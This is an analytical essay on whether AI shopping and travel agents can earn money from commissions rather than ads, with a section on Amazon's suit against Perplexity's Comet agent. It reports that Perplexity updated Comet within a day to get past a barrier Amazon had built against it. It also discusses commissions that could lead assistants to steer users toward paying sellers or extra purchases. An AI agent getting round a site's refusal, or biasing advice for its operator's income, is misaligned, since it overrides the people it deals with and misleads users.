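"Too early" explains little, because it could be said of almost any failed product. A poor checkout explains the evidence better than a general refusal to buy on an AI's advice, because Walmart's shoppers did buy when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart. Meta had a similar experience without an AI assistant. By August 2025 it had phased out checkout inside Facebook and Instagram and moved merchants back to their own websites. But in March 2026 Gap said it would let people buy its clothes inside Gemini.

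If a third as many people buy inside the chat as through links to shops, which is Walmart's figure, the operator needs three times the commission rate on chat purchases to earn the same amount. With the same shoppers and prices, Altman's 2 per cent affiliate fee on links would then have earned 50 per cent more than Instant Checkout's 4 per cent.

### How much shops sell through ChatGPT's links

Affiliate links earn money only when people click on them and buy something. In the largest study of this, published in *Frontiers*, Kaiser and Schulze (2026) collected a year of sales data, up to July 2025, from 973 online shops with combined revenue of $20 billion. They found more than 50,000 purchases by people who had come from unpaid links in ChatGPT, compared with 164 million from older channels such as search engines, email and affiliate sites.

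Visitors sent by ChatGPT bought less often than visitors from any of those channels except paid social media, according to Modern Retail (2025), though ChatGPT's conversion rate rose steadily during the year. ChatGPT did better with complicated purchases. Frankfurt School's *New study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT supplied less than 0.2 per cent of the shops' traffic.

At these volumes, a commission would have raised very little. If 50,000 orders from ChatGPT were of average value, they were worth about $6 million. A 4 per cent commission on them would have raised $240,000 in a year across nearly a thousand shops. The data are old for such a fast-growing product. According to Marketplace Pulse, the analytics company Northbeam found that AI search grew from 0.01 to 0.15 per cent of visits to its clients' websites by the end of 2025. A fifteenfold increase in commissions would still bring the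 total to only $3.6 million a year.

Counting clicks also misses some of the sales an assistant causes. If ChatGPT recommends a watch and the user later finds it through Google, the shop credits Google. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tried to measure this with volunteers who shared both their browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They looked at people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before an assistant recommended it, and compared the week after the recommendation with earlier weeks.

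Among these people, the share who searched Google for the brand rose from 2.9 to 7.2 per cent, the share who visited its own site rose from 3.1 to 5.5 per cent, and the share who opened one of its product pages at a retailer rose from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. These shares barely changed for rival brands that the assistant hadn't named in the same answer, so a general interest in shopping can't explain most of the effect. Some people may still have had the brand in mind already. Iannelli and Ai didn't observe any purchases, and they work for Scrunch AI, which runs the panel and keeps its size secret.

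If these figures are accurate, 1,000 such recommendations send about 24 extra people to the brand's site and 10 to a retailer. If 3 per cent of those 34 people bought the $120 suitcase, a 4 per cent commission on the one extra sale would be $4.80. OpenAI reportedly charged $60 for 1,000 ad impressions when its ads began. So assistants probably cause more sales than shops' records show, but too few for commissions at this rate to earn nearly as much as ads.

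ChatGPT may be more valuable to some shops than these averages suggest, because shops will pay more for new customers. Danker said ChatGPT brings Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, partly because heavy ChatGPT users aren't typical Walmart shoppers.

### ChatGPT Wallet and Muse

OpenAI's next attempt, ChatGPT Wallet, avoids several of Instant Checkout's problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent pays on the shop's own site, and the shop can accept the payment with its existing systems. An agent that uses the shop's ordinary checkout should be able to put several items in a basket and see current stock and tax.

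But OpenAI has also given up the contract that entitled it to 4 per cent. It takes no cut for now, and it would need a new source for the fee to start taking one. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the product feeds and business profiles that OpenAI encourages shops to set up. OpenAI might charge for these, or it might ask the card companies for a share of what they earn. When Visa announced in June that it had built its payment network into ChatGPT, neither company disclosed the terms.

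OpenAI launched Wallet only for American Pro subscribers, who pay about $200 a month, so Wallet's early sales won't show how much free users would buy.

Meta's Muse offers better evidence that people will buy through an agent. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up between 8 September and 21 October 2026. A quarter of them use it every day, and shopping is the most common use. Osmonbekov reports that Zuckerberg said Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than expected.

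Meta hasn't said how many purchases people made, so outsiders can't calculate the total. The average of more than $200 may also be misleading, because a few flights or laptops could have raised it and the first people to try a new agent may have more money than later users.

If each of the about 2.5 million people who use Muse every day made one $200 purchase a month, they would spend $6 billion a year. A 4 per cent fee would bring Meta $240 million, or $24 for each of Muse's 10 million users. That $24 is several times what a free ChatGPT user costs in computing, although Muse costs more to run. The total would still be tiny for Meta, whose ads earned $63.1 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $240 million every eight hours.

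Zuckerberg is therefore counting on either much greater growth in Muse or a higher fee. He also wants revenue from Muse earlier than usual because of its running costs. Meta spent almost $35 billion on servers and other long-term investments in the third quarter, and its cash flow after that spending was negative.

### What ChatGPT's ads earn

ChatGPT's annualised ad revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, was $1 billion at the end of August 2026. It reached $2 billion by the start of the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, as OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an industry event in early December. The figures come from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

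The $3 billion figure is a poor guide to a normal month, because shops spend heavily on ads around Cyber Monday and many cut back afterwards. The $2 billion figure is a better guide, but OpenAI won't have earned that much from ads in 2026 either. The company started selling ads in February to a small group of advertisers, and the run rate was still only half as high in August.

Ads are also a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so ads made up about 4 per cent.

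OpenAI doesn't publish ad revenue per free user, but ad revenue of $2 billion a year, spread over about 1.1 billion people who don't pay, comes to about $1.82 each. The true figure is a little lower because some of that revenue comes from ads shown to ChatGPT Go subscribers. Each free user costs an estimated $5 to $6.50 a year in computing, so ads at this pace cover roughly a third of the cost. Ad revenue would have to reach between $5.5 billion and $7.2 billion a year to cover all of it.

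That growth is plausible, since the run rate doubled in about three months. Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars" a year from each American user, nearly all of it from ads. ChatGPT's $1.82 is a worldwide average that includes many countries where advertisers pay much less, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is so large that ChatGPT could probably earn several times more from ads before reaching any natural limit.

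### The purchases that would match the ads

At Altman's 2 per cent commission, a free user who made one $200 purchase a year would bring in $4, more than twice what ads earn from a free user. This comparison overstates what commissions would earn, because most free users may never buy anything through ChatGPT. The table shows how much free users would have to buy in total for commissions to reach various targets.

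| Target | Purchases needed at 2% | Purchases needed at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Match ads at $2 billion a year | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Cover free users' computing at $5 each | $275 billion | $138 billion |
| Cover free users' computing at $6.50 each | $358 billion | $179 billion |

Amazon's shopping assistant drove $12 billion of sales in 2025, according to PPC Land, but it did so in the world's largest online shop, with customers who had come to buy something. To earn as much from a 4 per cent commission as it now earns from ads, ChatGPT would have to drive about four times as many sales by value, on other companies' sites.

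Spread over all free users, $50 billion is only $45 each. If 6 per cent of them bought, the share in Radial's survey who had tried ordering through an assistant, each buyer would have to spend about $760 a year, or nearly four purchases of $200. That is a lot when most of them would be trying it for the first time, but it isn't absurd. Researching products with ChatGPT is much more common. In December 2025, 35 per cent of Gen Z adults who use the internet in the United States told Forrester that they had searched for products there in the past month, as did 32 per cent of Millennials and 23 per cent of Gen X. Far fewer of the older respondents had.

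Muse would need much more to meet Zuckerberg's hopes. To match the "several hundreds" that Meta's apps earn from each American, say $300 a year, Muse would need each user to make $7,500 of purchases a year at a 4 per cent commission, or about three $200 purchases a month.

McKinsey and the trade group ICSC forecast that American retail sales through AI-powered shopping could reach as much as $1 trillion in 2030, according to Retail Brew. That would be roughly $2,900 for each of about 340 million Americans. Even if one company handled all of those sales and charged a 4 per cent commission, it would earn less than $120 per person.

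If Meta charged merchants 15 per cent, as Amazon does, it would need only $2,000 of purchases to earn $300. It might be able to charge this much if Muse brought shops as many customers as Amazon does. But merchants were already complaining about paying 4 per cent, and Meta would be charging nearly four times as much while some competitors charged nothing. Meta could also earn part of the $300 from ads if it decided to put them in Muse.

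### Profit from one shopping session

An average over all users hides what happens in each session. The operator's expected profit from one is

$$\pi = c\,r\,p - k$$

where $c$ is the conversion rate, $r$ the take rate, $p$ the price of the purchase and $k$ the cost of running the agent. Suppose 3 per cent of sessions end in the sale of a $120 suitcase and the take rate is 4 per cent. Commissions then bring in 0.03 × 0.04 × $120, or 14.4 cents per session. If the session costs 2.6 cents to run, the operator makes 11.8 cents. If it costs 22 cents, the operator loses 7.6 cents.

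Refunds reduce the income but not the running cost. If customers return a share $f$ of their purchases and the operator gives back its commission on them, the profit becomes

$$\pi = c\,(1-f)\,r\,p - k$$

Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The 20 per cent refund rate and the 3 per cent conversion rate are invented. The fall in the conversion rate to 1 per cent is based on Walmart's experience with checkout inside the chat.

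| Per session, in cents | Commission income | Profit if a session costs 2.6 | Profit if a session costs 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of sessions end in a sale, 4% take rate | 14.4 | 11.8 | −7.6 |
| Customers return one purchase in five | 11.5 | 8.9 | −10.5 |
| Only 1% of sessions end in a sale | 3.8 | 1.2 | −18.2 |
| The take rate falls to 2.5% | 2.4 | −0.2 | −19.6 |

Profit depends on the agent's running cost as much as on what the seller pays. An agent that costs 22 cents per session loses money in every row, so operators need cheaper agents to profit from commissions on ordinary goods. Zuckerberg's plan to make Muse ten times as efficient within a year would cut that cost to 2.2 cents. More expensive purchases also help, because a $1,200 laptop earns ten times the commission of the suitcase and may take no more computing to find.

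In the first row, commissions compare well with ads. At $3 per click, the operator would need an ad click in almost 5 per cent of sessions to earn the same 14.4 cents per session. In the third row, a click in 1.3 per cent of sessions would be enough. OpenAI could also show an ad without first paying for an agent to browse 20 pages.

### Sales the shop would have made anyway

The take rate falls in the last row because a seller should care only about incremental sales. Suppose the shop keeps $6 on each $120 suitcase before it pays any commission. If ChatGPT brings the shop 100 orders and half of those customers would have bought the suitcase anyway, the shop earns an extra $300 (50 × $6) before commission. A 4 per cent commission is $4.80 on each of the 100 orders, or $480 in total, leaving the shop $180 worse off.

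In general, a commission is worth paying only if

$$r \le s\,m$$

where $s$ is the share of sales that are incremental and $m$ is the shop's profit before commission as a share of the price. Here $s$ is 50 per cent and $m$ is 5 per cent, so the shop shouldn't pay more than 2.5 per cent. This may be part of the reason merchants found OpenAI's fee too high while paying Amazon 15 per cent. A small merchant would lose most of its Amazon sales if it left Amazon, but someone who finds its product through ChatGPT can still go and buy it from the merchant's own site.

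Shops can measure $s$ with a randomised trial that shows the agent to only some visitors. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) provides this kind of evidence for an agent that works for the shop, but *From Prompt to Purchase* can't. *Selling in the Wild* randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across about 100 websites to one of four groups, which had no sales assistant, a human, an ordinary advanced AI model, or Javo, an AI agent trained on sales conversations. Compared with no assistant, Javo raised the conversion rate by 8 per cent and revenue per visitor by 10 per cent.

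Only about 8 per cent of visitors talked to Javo, so the gain presumably came from them. Suppose 1,000 visitors would have placed 30 orders without Javo and 32.4 with it, and about 81 of them talked to it. If those 81 were otherwise as likely to buy as the average visitor, they would have placed about 2.4 orders anyway and Javo added another 2.4, so half of their orders would be incremental. If they were already twice as likely to buy as the average visitor, only a third would be.

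Those visitors had already come to the shop. A general assistant can send a shop customers who would never have found it otherwise, so a larger share of the sales it brings could be incremental. That share could also be smaller for a famous shop such as Walmart, which many people would have visited anyway.

The trial also suggests that an assistant needs special training to sell. Revenue per visitor was 16.9 per cent higher with Javo than with the ordinary model, but only 10 per cent higher than with no assistant. This implies that the ordinary model earned about 6 per cent less than no assistant, though the margins of error are wide. An operator that relied on commissions could close that gap by training its assistant to sell, but the assistant would then be selling to users as well as advising them.

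Advertisers also pay for sales they would have made anyway. Iannelli and Ai cite large field experiments in which ads were credited with many times more sales than they caused, often because people who clicked on a search ad were already planning to visit the shop. ChatGPT's ads may have the same problem. But a shop that discovers this can bid half as much in an ad auction and still take part, whereas if it owes a fixed 4 per cent commission, it can only pay that rate or leave.

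### What an equal rate costs the operator

Altman's equal cut makes this harder because a single rate has to suit shops with very different profits. One shop might keep $6 on a $120 suitcase, while another keeps $40 on one at the same price. If half the sales are incremental for both, the first shop should leave if the rate rises above 2.5 per cent, and the second if it rises above 16.7 per cent.

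At a 2.5 per cent commission, the operator earns $3 from each sale at either shop. At 16.7 per cent, it loses the first shop but earns $20 from each sale at the second. If the two shops sell equally well, the operator earns more than three times as much at the higher rate, and even more if some of the first shop's customers move to the second.

An operator that wants to make the most money from an equal commission may therefore set it too high for shops with thin margins, which often have the lowest prices. It could charge a lower rate for suitcases than for cosmetics, but margins also differ between shops in the same trade, and every new rate creates another incentive for the assistant to favor some purchases over others. In an ad auction, the shop that keeps $40 would probably outbid the other for the space below the answer, but the answer could still recommend the shop that keeps $6.

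## What travel booking shows about commissions

Shopify merchants balked at paying OpenAI 4 per cent, but hotels routinely pay more than three times that rate to online travel agencies such as Booking.com and Expedia, which sell rooms and flights from many suppliers. Airlines also used to pay agents a standard commission, but they stopped. The travel industry therefore offers a long record of what happens to commissions when sellers find other ways to reach customers.

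### Why hotels pay more than airlines

Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, Priceline and Agoda, had $26.9 billion of revenue in 2025, according to its annual report (Booking Holdings, 2026). It spent $8.2 billion on marketing, according to filing data from edgar.tools. Quartr's *Booking Holdings (BKNG) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts this spending at 4.4 per cent of gross bookings, the total value of the travel that customers booked. Gross bookings were therefore about $186 billion, and Booking kept about 14.5 per cent of them. Expedia kept almost the same share in the third quarter of 2025, when it earned $4.4 billion on $30.7 billion of bookings, according to PYMNTS's *Expedia Posts Record Quarter Fueled by AI and B2B Growth*.

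These averages combine high commissions on rooms with much lower ones on flights. Lodging made up 80 per cent of Expedia's revenue in 2025 and air tickets only 3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *Expedia Group Inc*. Assuming tickets were 15 to 20 per cent of what customers spent through Expedia, the company earned between 2 and 3 per cent on them. Booking Holdings sold 68 million air tickets in 2025 for $16.8 billion, or about $247 each, and told investors that flights bring it new customers. Those customers may later book a hotel, which earns the company more.

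The main reason for the difference is that the hotel market is so fragmented. Booking.com's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports about 4.4 million properties. A visitor to Lyon can't name most of the hotels there, and a family-run hotel can't advertise in every country its guests come from. Ehsan (2026), in *How Booking Holdings and Expedia Are Taking Opposite Bets on AI Shopping*, cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of Booking's room nights come from the top global hotel brands. By contrast, a handful of airlines fly most routes, and many passengers already have an account with one of them.

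An empty hotel room costs little to fill, so a hotel with a spare $150 room is better off with $127.50 after commission than with nothing. Some people use this to explain high hotel fees, but it can't explain why airlines pay less, because an empty aircraft seat is just as cheap to fill.

Big hotel chains have tried to follow the airlines. They spent a decade persuading guests to book directly, most famously through Hilton's "Stop Clicking Around" campaign, as O'Neill (2026) recounts in *Hotels Spent $100 Million Fighting OTAs. Did It Actually Work?*

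### How American airlines ended the standard commission

A speaker at a U.S. House hearing said that before Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, they agreed among themselves to pay travel agents a commission of only about 7 per cent. After deregulation, airlines competed for agents' favour, and commissions rose to about 10 per cent plus bonuses. Delta was the first to cut commissions, in February 1995. The table shows how later cuts changed an agent's earnings on two domestic round trips.

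| Date | Base commission | On a $400 ticket | On an $800 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10% | $40 | $80 |
| February 1995 | 10%, at most $50 | $40 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8%, at most $50 | $32 | $50 |
| October 1999 | 5%, at most $50 | $20 | $40 |
| August 2001 | 5%, at most $20 | $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 |

Airlines still relied on agents when they cut the fee. Agents ticketed roughly eight in ten of Delta's passengers when it introduced the cap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delta Caps Travel Agent Commissions* (1995). Delta could impose the cap anyway because most big airlines quickly did the same, which left agents with few better-paying airlines to recommend.

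After settling an antitrust case, TWA restored its old commission while other airlines kept their caps. Its sales didn't increase, and it brought the cap back several months later. Agents apparently didn't steer many passengers towards the airline that paid them more. This is mildly reassuring about whether commissions bias recommendations, but it is a small test, covering one airline for a few months.

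The airlines did not end the commission altogether until they could sell online. By 2002 they had created their own booking site, Orbitz, according to Travel Weekly's *Hard to love*. Delta stopped paying base commissions on 14 March that year, citing the much lower cost of electronic sales in a statement carried by AccessWDUN. Of the ten largest American airlines, all but Alaska and Southwest stopped paying them that month, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

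Delta ended its equal base commission but kept individually negotiated commissions for agencies that achieved "superior sales results", according to Travel Weekly's *Delta cuts base pay to zero*. This is a problem for Altman's equal cut. An airline that pays every agent the same rate pays for many sales it would have made anyway, while a bonus for extra sales at least buys additional business. Sellers who deal with AI assistants will have the same reason to prefer commissions that give the assistant an incentive to steer users toward them.

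Agents began charging passengers instead, and the Universities of Wisconsin's *Fox World Travel Booking Fees* shows that some still do. University travellers pay the agency $6 to book an air ticket online, and $31.50 or $41.50 if one of its staff books it for them. They pay nothing to book only a hotel or car online, presumably because hotels and car hire firms still pay commission.

### Ryanair and the "pirates"

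Ryanair, Europe's largest airline, spent years attacking online travel agencies (OTAs) for scraping its fares, or copying them from its website with software. It complained that the agencies resold its flights at higher prices, added booking fees and overcharged for bags, according to Skift (2024). It called them "OTA pirates", and in July 2024 it was still fighting Booking.com in court over scraping, as Travel Weekly notes.

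By then Ryanair had begun to license some agencies. It approved Expedia, Kiwi, lastminute.com and several others in 2024, and Booking Holdings joined them in August 2025. The airline kept control of the price and its direct relationship with the customer. Ryanair's *What is a Partnered OTA?* explains that someone who buys a package from a partner books the flight on Ryanair's site, without leaving the agency's page, and becomes a direct customer of the airline. Expedia's customers also skip the identity check that Ryanair imposed on people who booked through unapproved agencies, according to Travolution's *Expedia Group becomes Ryanair’s latest approved OTA*.

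An agency that earns nothing on the seat can still earn commission on the hotel it sells in the same package. Ryanair's refusal therefore turned out to be a bargaining position, and Amazon's refusal of Muse may be one too. But Ryanair had strong bargaining power because it could fill its aircraft through its own website while the agencies waited.

### What AI agents can book

Since its launch, Muse has booked flights for Americans through Duffel, a London company that connects apps to airlines' booking systems. Duffel says this gives Muse access to more than 500 airlines. According to PhocusWire, Duffel supplies the options, the user confirms one, Stripe provides a single-use card number, and Duffel issues the ticket as the travel agency. In most cases the airline is the merchant of record, the company that takes the payment and normally handles refunds. Muse can also book on an airline's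 own website.

Hotels came later. Expedia announced on 22 September 2026 that Americans would be able to book its hotels through Muse, and the service went live in November, according to The Hotel Blueprint's *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (2026). Expedia's shares fell 7.7 per cent the day after the announcement, and Booking's fell 5.1 per cent although it had signed no deal, The Hotel Blueprint reported at the time. Booking stayed out of Muse at first, but its subsidiary Agoda began taking hotel bookings through Muse in Singapore at the end of October.

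Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, began completing hotel bookings in the United States in August. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* that users pay with Google Pay, while the hotel or agency remains the merchant of record. Users still have to buy flights elsewhere.

In ChatGPT, travel companies mostly offer apps that help people search and then send them elsewhere to pay. The hotel group Accor did this in January, and Radisson and Motel 6 followed in July, according to *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026). Even the search doesn't always work, and an operator can't earn a referral fee through an app that its assistant doesn't use. Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) tested apps from Booking.com, Expedia and Viator. ChatGPT at first said it couldn't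 use them, although the testers had connected them, while Claude used its versions with little trouble.

Booking also has its own agent, Lola, which Dent (2026) describes in *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent*. Booking would rather its customers used Lola, just as Amazon would rather its customers used Alexa for Shopping.

Airlines disagree about whether to let AI agents book flights. easyJet lets customers find, compare and book its flights in Meta's Muse (Falconer, 2026, *easyJet brings AI-powered travel planning and booking to customers through Meta’s Muse*). On 11 November, United banned AI agents from booking or changing its tickets, even when the passenger approves every step (Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents"*).

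United cited security and federal rules for its ban, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). One rule requires passengers to confirm at check-in that their bags contain nothing prohibited. That is a good reason to stop an AI agent from checking someone in, but not from buying the ticket. A commercial motive fits the ban better. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that the airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby, doesn't want AI agents to become a new intermediary between United and its passengers, as online travel agencies did a generation ago.

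The amounts Meta and Google earn from these bookings don't appear to be public. Zuckerberg has announced a fee for Muse but no rate. On flights, the money may have to come from the passenger. Duffel advertises that companies using its system can add a mark-up to the fare and sell extra bags and seats. A company that sold bags this way would have a reason to make its assistant recommend a checked bag.

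### The commission on a $600 trip

An agency that earned 15 per cent on a $350 hotel booking and 2 per cent on a $250 flight would collect $57.50. The flight price is close to the average for a ticket sold by Booking.

An assistant that only refers the customer gets a share of the agency's commission. Booking spends about 30 per cent of its revenue on marketing, including payments to search engines and other sites that send it customers. The table uses 30 per cent as a rough guess at the assistant's share.

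| Arrangement | From the hotel | From the flight | Assistant's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is itself the agency | $52.50 | $5.00 | $57.50 |
| It refers the customer to an agency | $15.75 | $1.50 | $17.25 |
| It refers the customer, but the flight pays nothing | $15.75 | $0 | $15.75 |
| The hotel pays Altman's 2 per cent directly, and the airline nothing | $7.00 | $0 | $7.00 |
| The traveller takes the advice and books elsewhere | $0 | $0 | $0 |

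In the second row the agency keeps $40.25. If travellers also cancelled one hotel booking in four, the $15.75 in the third row would fall to an average of $11.81.

A popular assistant could bargain for more than 30 per cent. Ehsan reports that around 65 per cent of Booking's consumer business comes directly. If Booking spent all its marketing money on winning the rest, it paid about 12 or 13 per cent of the value of those bookings, which is nearly the whole commission. Booking can afford this because some of those customers later come back directly. If they came back to the assistant instead, Booking would have less reason to pay so much.

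### When a booking goes wrong

The agency's larger share pays for work the assistant doesn't do. Duffel watches for cancelled flights, lets Muse users change some bookings themselves and has staff on call at all hours. Google leaves customer service to the hotel or agency. Human help is expensive compared with a referral fee. Fox World Travel charges its university customers $20 for each call or chat outside working hours, more than the $17.25 an assistant might earn from the whole trip.

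Responsibility for the agent's mistakes is harder to assign. Suppose Muse books a non-refundable $250 flight for 10 July when the user wanted 10 June. The airline and Duffel have both supplied what Muse ordered. Duffel's chief executive, Steve Domin, told PhocusWire that Meta is responsible for explaining fare rules and for making sure users confirm what they are booking. Confirmation should catch many errors, but it also lets Meta argue that the user approved the wrong date. If the user let Muse book without asking, nobody will have checked the date. Refunding the ticket would cost Meta the referral income from about 15 trips.

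Travellers already get caught between two companies when a booking goes wrong. Newswav's *Blame game* describes a passenger who bought a business-class ticket through Booking.com and ended up in economy on Air Algérie. The airline told him to ask the agency that had issued the ticket, and Booking.com told him to ask the airline. An assistant would add a third company to the dispute. Cross reports that United has reserved the right to cancel reservations made by unauthorised agents, so a passenger could lose even a correct booking.

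### Whether travel could pay for a free tier

A $15.75 commission on one hotel stay would cover a year's computing costs for two or three free ChatGPT users. But because the assistant's share is only 4.5 per cent of the room price, covering all free users would take $122 billion to $160 billion of completed hotel stays a year. That is 66 to 86 per cent of everything Booking Holdings sold in 2025.

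Language models bring in "significantly below one percent" of Booking's room nights, according to Ehsan. Even if they brought in 1 per cent of Booking's sales other than flights, that would be $1.7 billion of travel. A 4.5 per cent fee on those sales would raise $76 million, or 7 cents for each free ChatGPT user.

Duffel, which would benefit from more bookings by AI agents, cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that agents will handle nearly a third of international reservations by the end of the decade. Booking and Expedia together sell about $300 billion of travel a year. If a single assistant handled a third of that, the same fee would bring in roughly $4.6 billion, less than the free tier's computing cost of at least $5.5 billion. So even a dominant assistant would need another source of income. In the survey Constantin cites, only 9 per cent of people wanted AI to buy things for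 them.

Travel commissions can therefore help fund a free tier but not fully fund it. Much of the same money may reach assistants sooner through advertising. Travel questions were already the most likely to trigger an ad in ChatGPT. A quarter of Booking's marketing budget would equal ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue before Cyber Monday, and Booking could move that money from search engines to ChatGPT without letting OpenAI handle any reservations.

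## Whether sellers can keep agents out

United has reserved the right to cancel bookings made by AI agents it hasn't authorised, but it has to identify those bookings first. Amazon also has difficulty identifying shopping agents. It has tried blocking them with software, and it has sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

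The dispute began a year before the lawsuit, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which sets out Amazon's side. In November 2024, Amazon complained about Buy with Pro, a Perplexity feature that bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts Perplexity managed. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

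Perplexity released Comet in July 2025. Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet's agent on 19 August, and says Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got past it. On 31 October Amazon formally demanded that Perplexity stop, and on 4 November it sued in a federal court in California.

Amazon asked the court to ban Comet's agent from its store, order Perplexity to destroy the customer data the agent had collected, and award damages. It put its losses at well over $260,000. Amazon's advertisers pay only for ads shown to people, so Amazon said in the complaint that its engineers had to spend time filtering out the ads that agents loaded. It also said the agent might miss the best price or fail to offer a customer the chance to add an item to a delivery already planned.

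Perplexity said that customers' login details stayed on their devices and never reached its servers. "Easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers," it added in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), and it accused Amazon of caring more about showing ads. Keeping passwords on the device addresses only part of Amazon's privacy complaint, because the agent could still send other account details elsewhere. The judge later found strong evidence that Comet's agent did this.

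### The anti-hacking law

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law of 1986 against breaking into computers. The government can prosecute people under it, and victims can sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* breaks down what Amazon had to show about Perplexity:

1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorisation, or went beyond what it had.
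3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The computer was a "protected" one, which in practice covers almost any computer connected to the internet.
5. The access caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also sued under a similar California law, which defines access more broadly.

The second point looked like the hard one, because Comet's users had given the agent permission to enter their accounts but Amazon had refused it. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney decided that Amazon's refusal probably outweighed the users' permission. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a case about a company that let people manage several social media accounts in one place. The appeals court held there that users' consent wasn't enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out.

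Chesney also accepted that Amazon had lost more than $5,000, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using Comet's agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data. PPC Land (2026) reported that Perplexity wanted Amazon to put up a $1 billion bond in case the order turned out to be wrong, but Chesney required none.

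The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, put it on hold while it heard Perplexity's appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026).

### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges threw the injunction out. They concentrated on the first point in the list and asked who was accessing Amazon's computers. The answer depended on how Comet works:

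1. The user asks the agent to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, fetches a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions for the next step, such as opening a product page.
5. The browser follows them, and Amazon's servers receive another request from the user's computer.

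Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the clearest account of this came from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and three other organisations filed in support of Perplexity.

The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person or a company. They concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, because the agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

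Both the user and Perplexity can direct the agent, so calling it a tool doesn't by itself settle who is entering Amazon's computers. The user may say only "buy me a cabin suitcase", and Perplexity's model then chooses every click. Amazon argued that servers giving such detailed instructions inside a customer's account were hardly passive. The judges replied that the servers did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

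They also had reason to read the law narrowly because it is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, customers who had only asked its browser to order something might be guilty of helping, which would be a strange result.

The details of the connection also explain why the judges didn't follow *Power Ventures*. The table compares Muse, which no court has considered, with the cases that the law firm Ropes & Gray discusses.

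| Software | What contacted the website | Result under the anti-hacking law |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures' account manager | The company's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook | The company was liable |
| BrandTotal's browser extension | Nothing new: it collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer | The court declined to find unauthorised access |
| Perplexity's Comet | The user's browser, following instructions from Perplexity's servers | Amazon was unlikely to win |
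| Meta's Muse | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Untested |

The Ninth Circuit also thought an injunction would do more harm than good. Cooley reports that the court found Amazon's evidence about missed prices and poor product choices weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

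### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling lifted an order against Perplexity but didn't require Amazon to do anything. Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later without asking a court. According to a footnote, Amazon can still control access through the terms its users accept.

Smith and the other judges decided only that Amazon would probably fail on two claims, given the evidence so far, and sent the case back to Chesney's court. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Judges outside the western states don't have to follow the decision.

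An agent that runs in the cloud may get less protection. When Muse opens a shop's website, Meta's computers make the request, so Meta can't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. Meta could still argue that the user is accessing the shop and has merely rented a computer to do it. But the law firms Cooley, Ropes & Gray, and Wilson Sonsini all warn developers that connecting their servers directly to the website's is riskier.

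The result could also change if the operator had more control. Cooley doesn't discuss commissions, but if an operator earned a fee from some shops and ranked them higher, Amazon could argue that the operator was deciding where the agent went. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Perplexity. The Knight Institute called the ruling a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. Those journalists and researchers also use software to collect data, which a broad anti-hacking law could make a crime.

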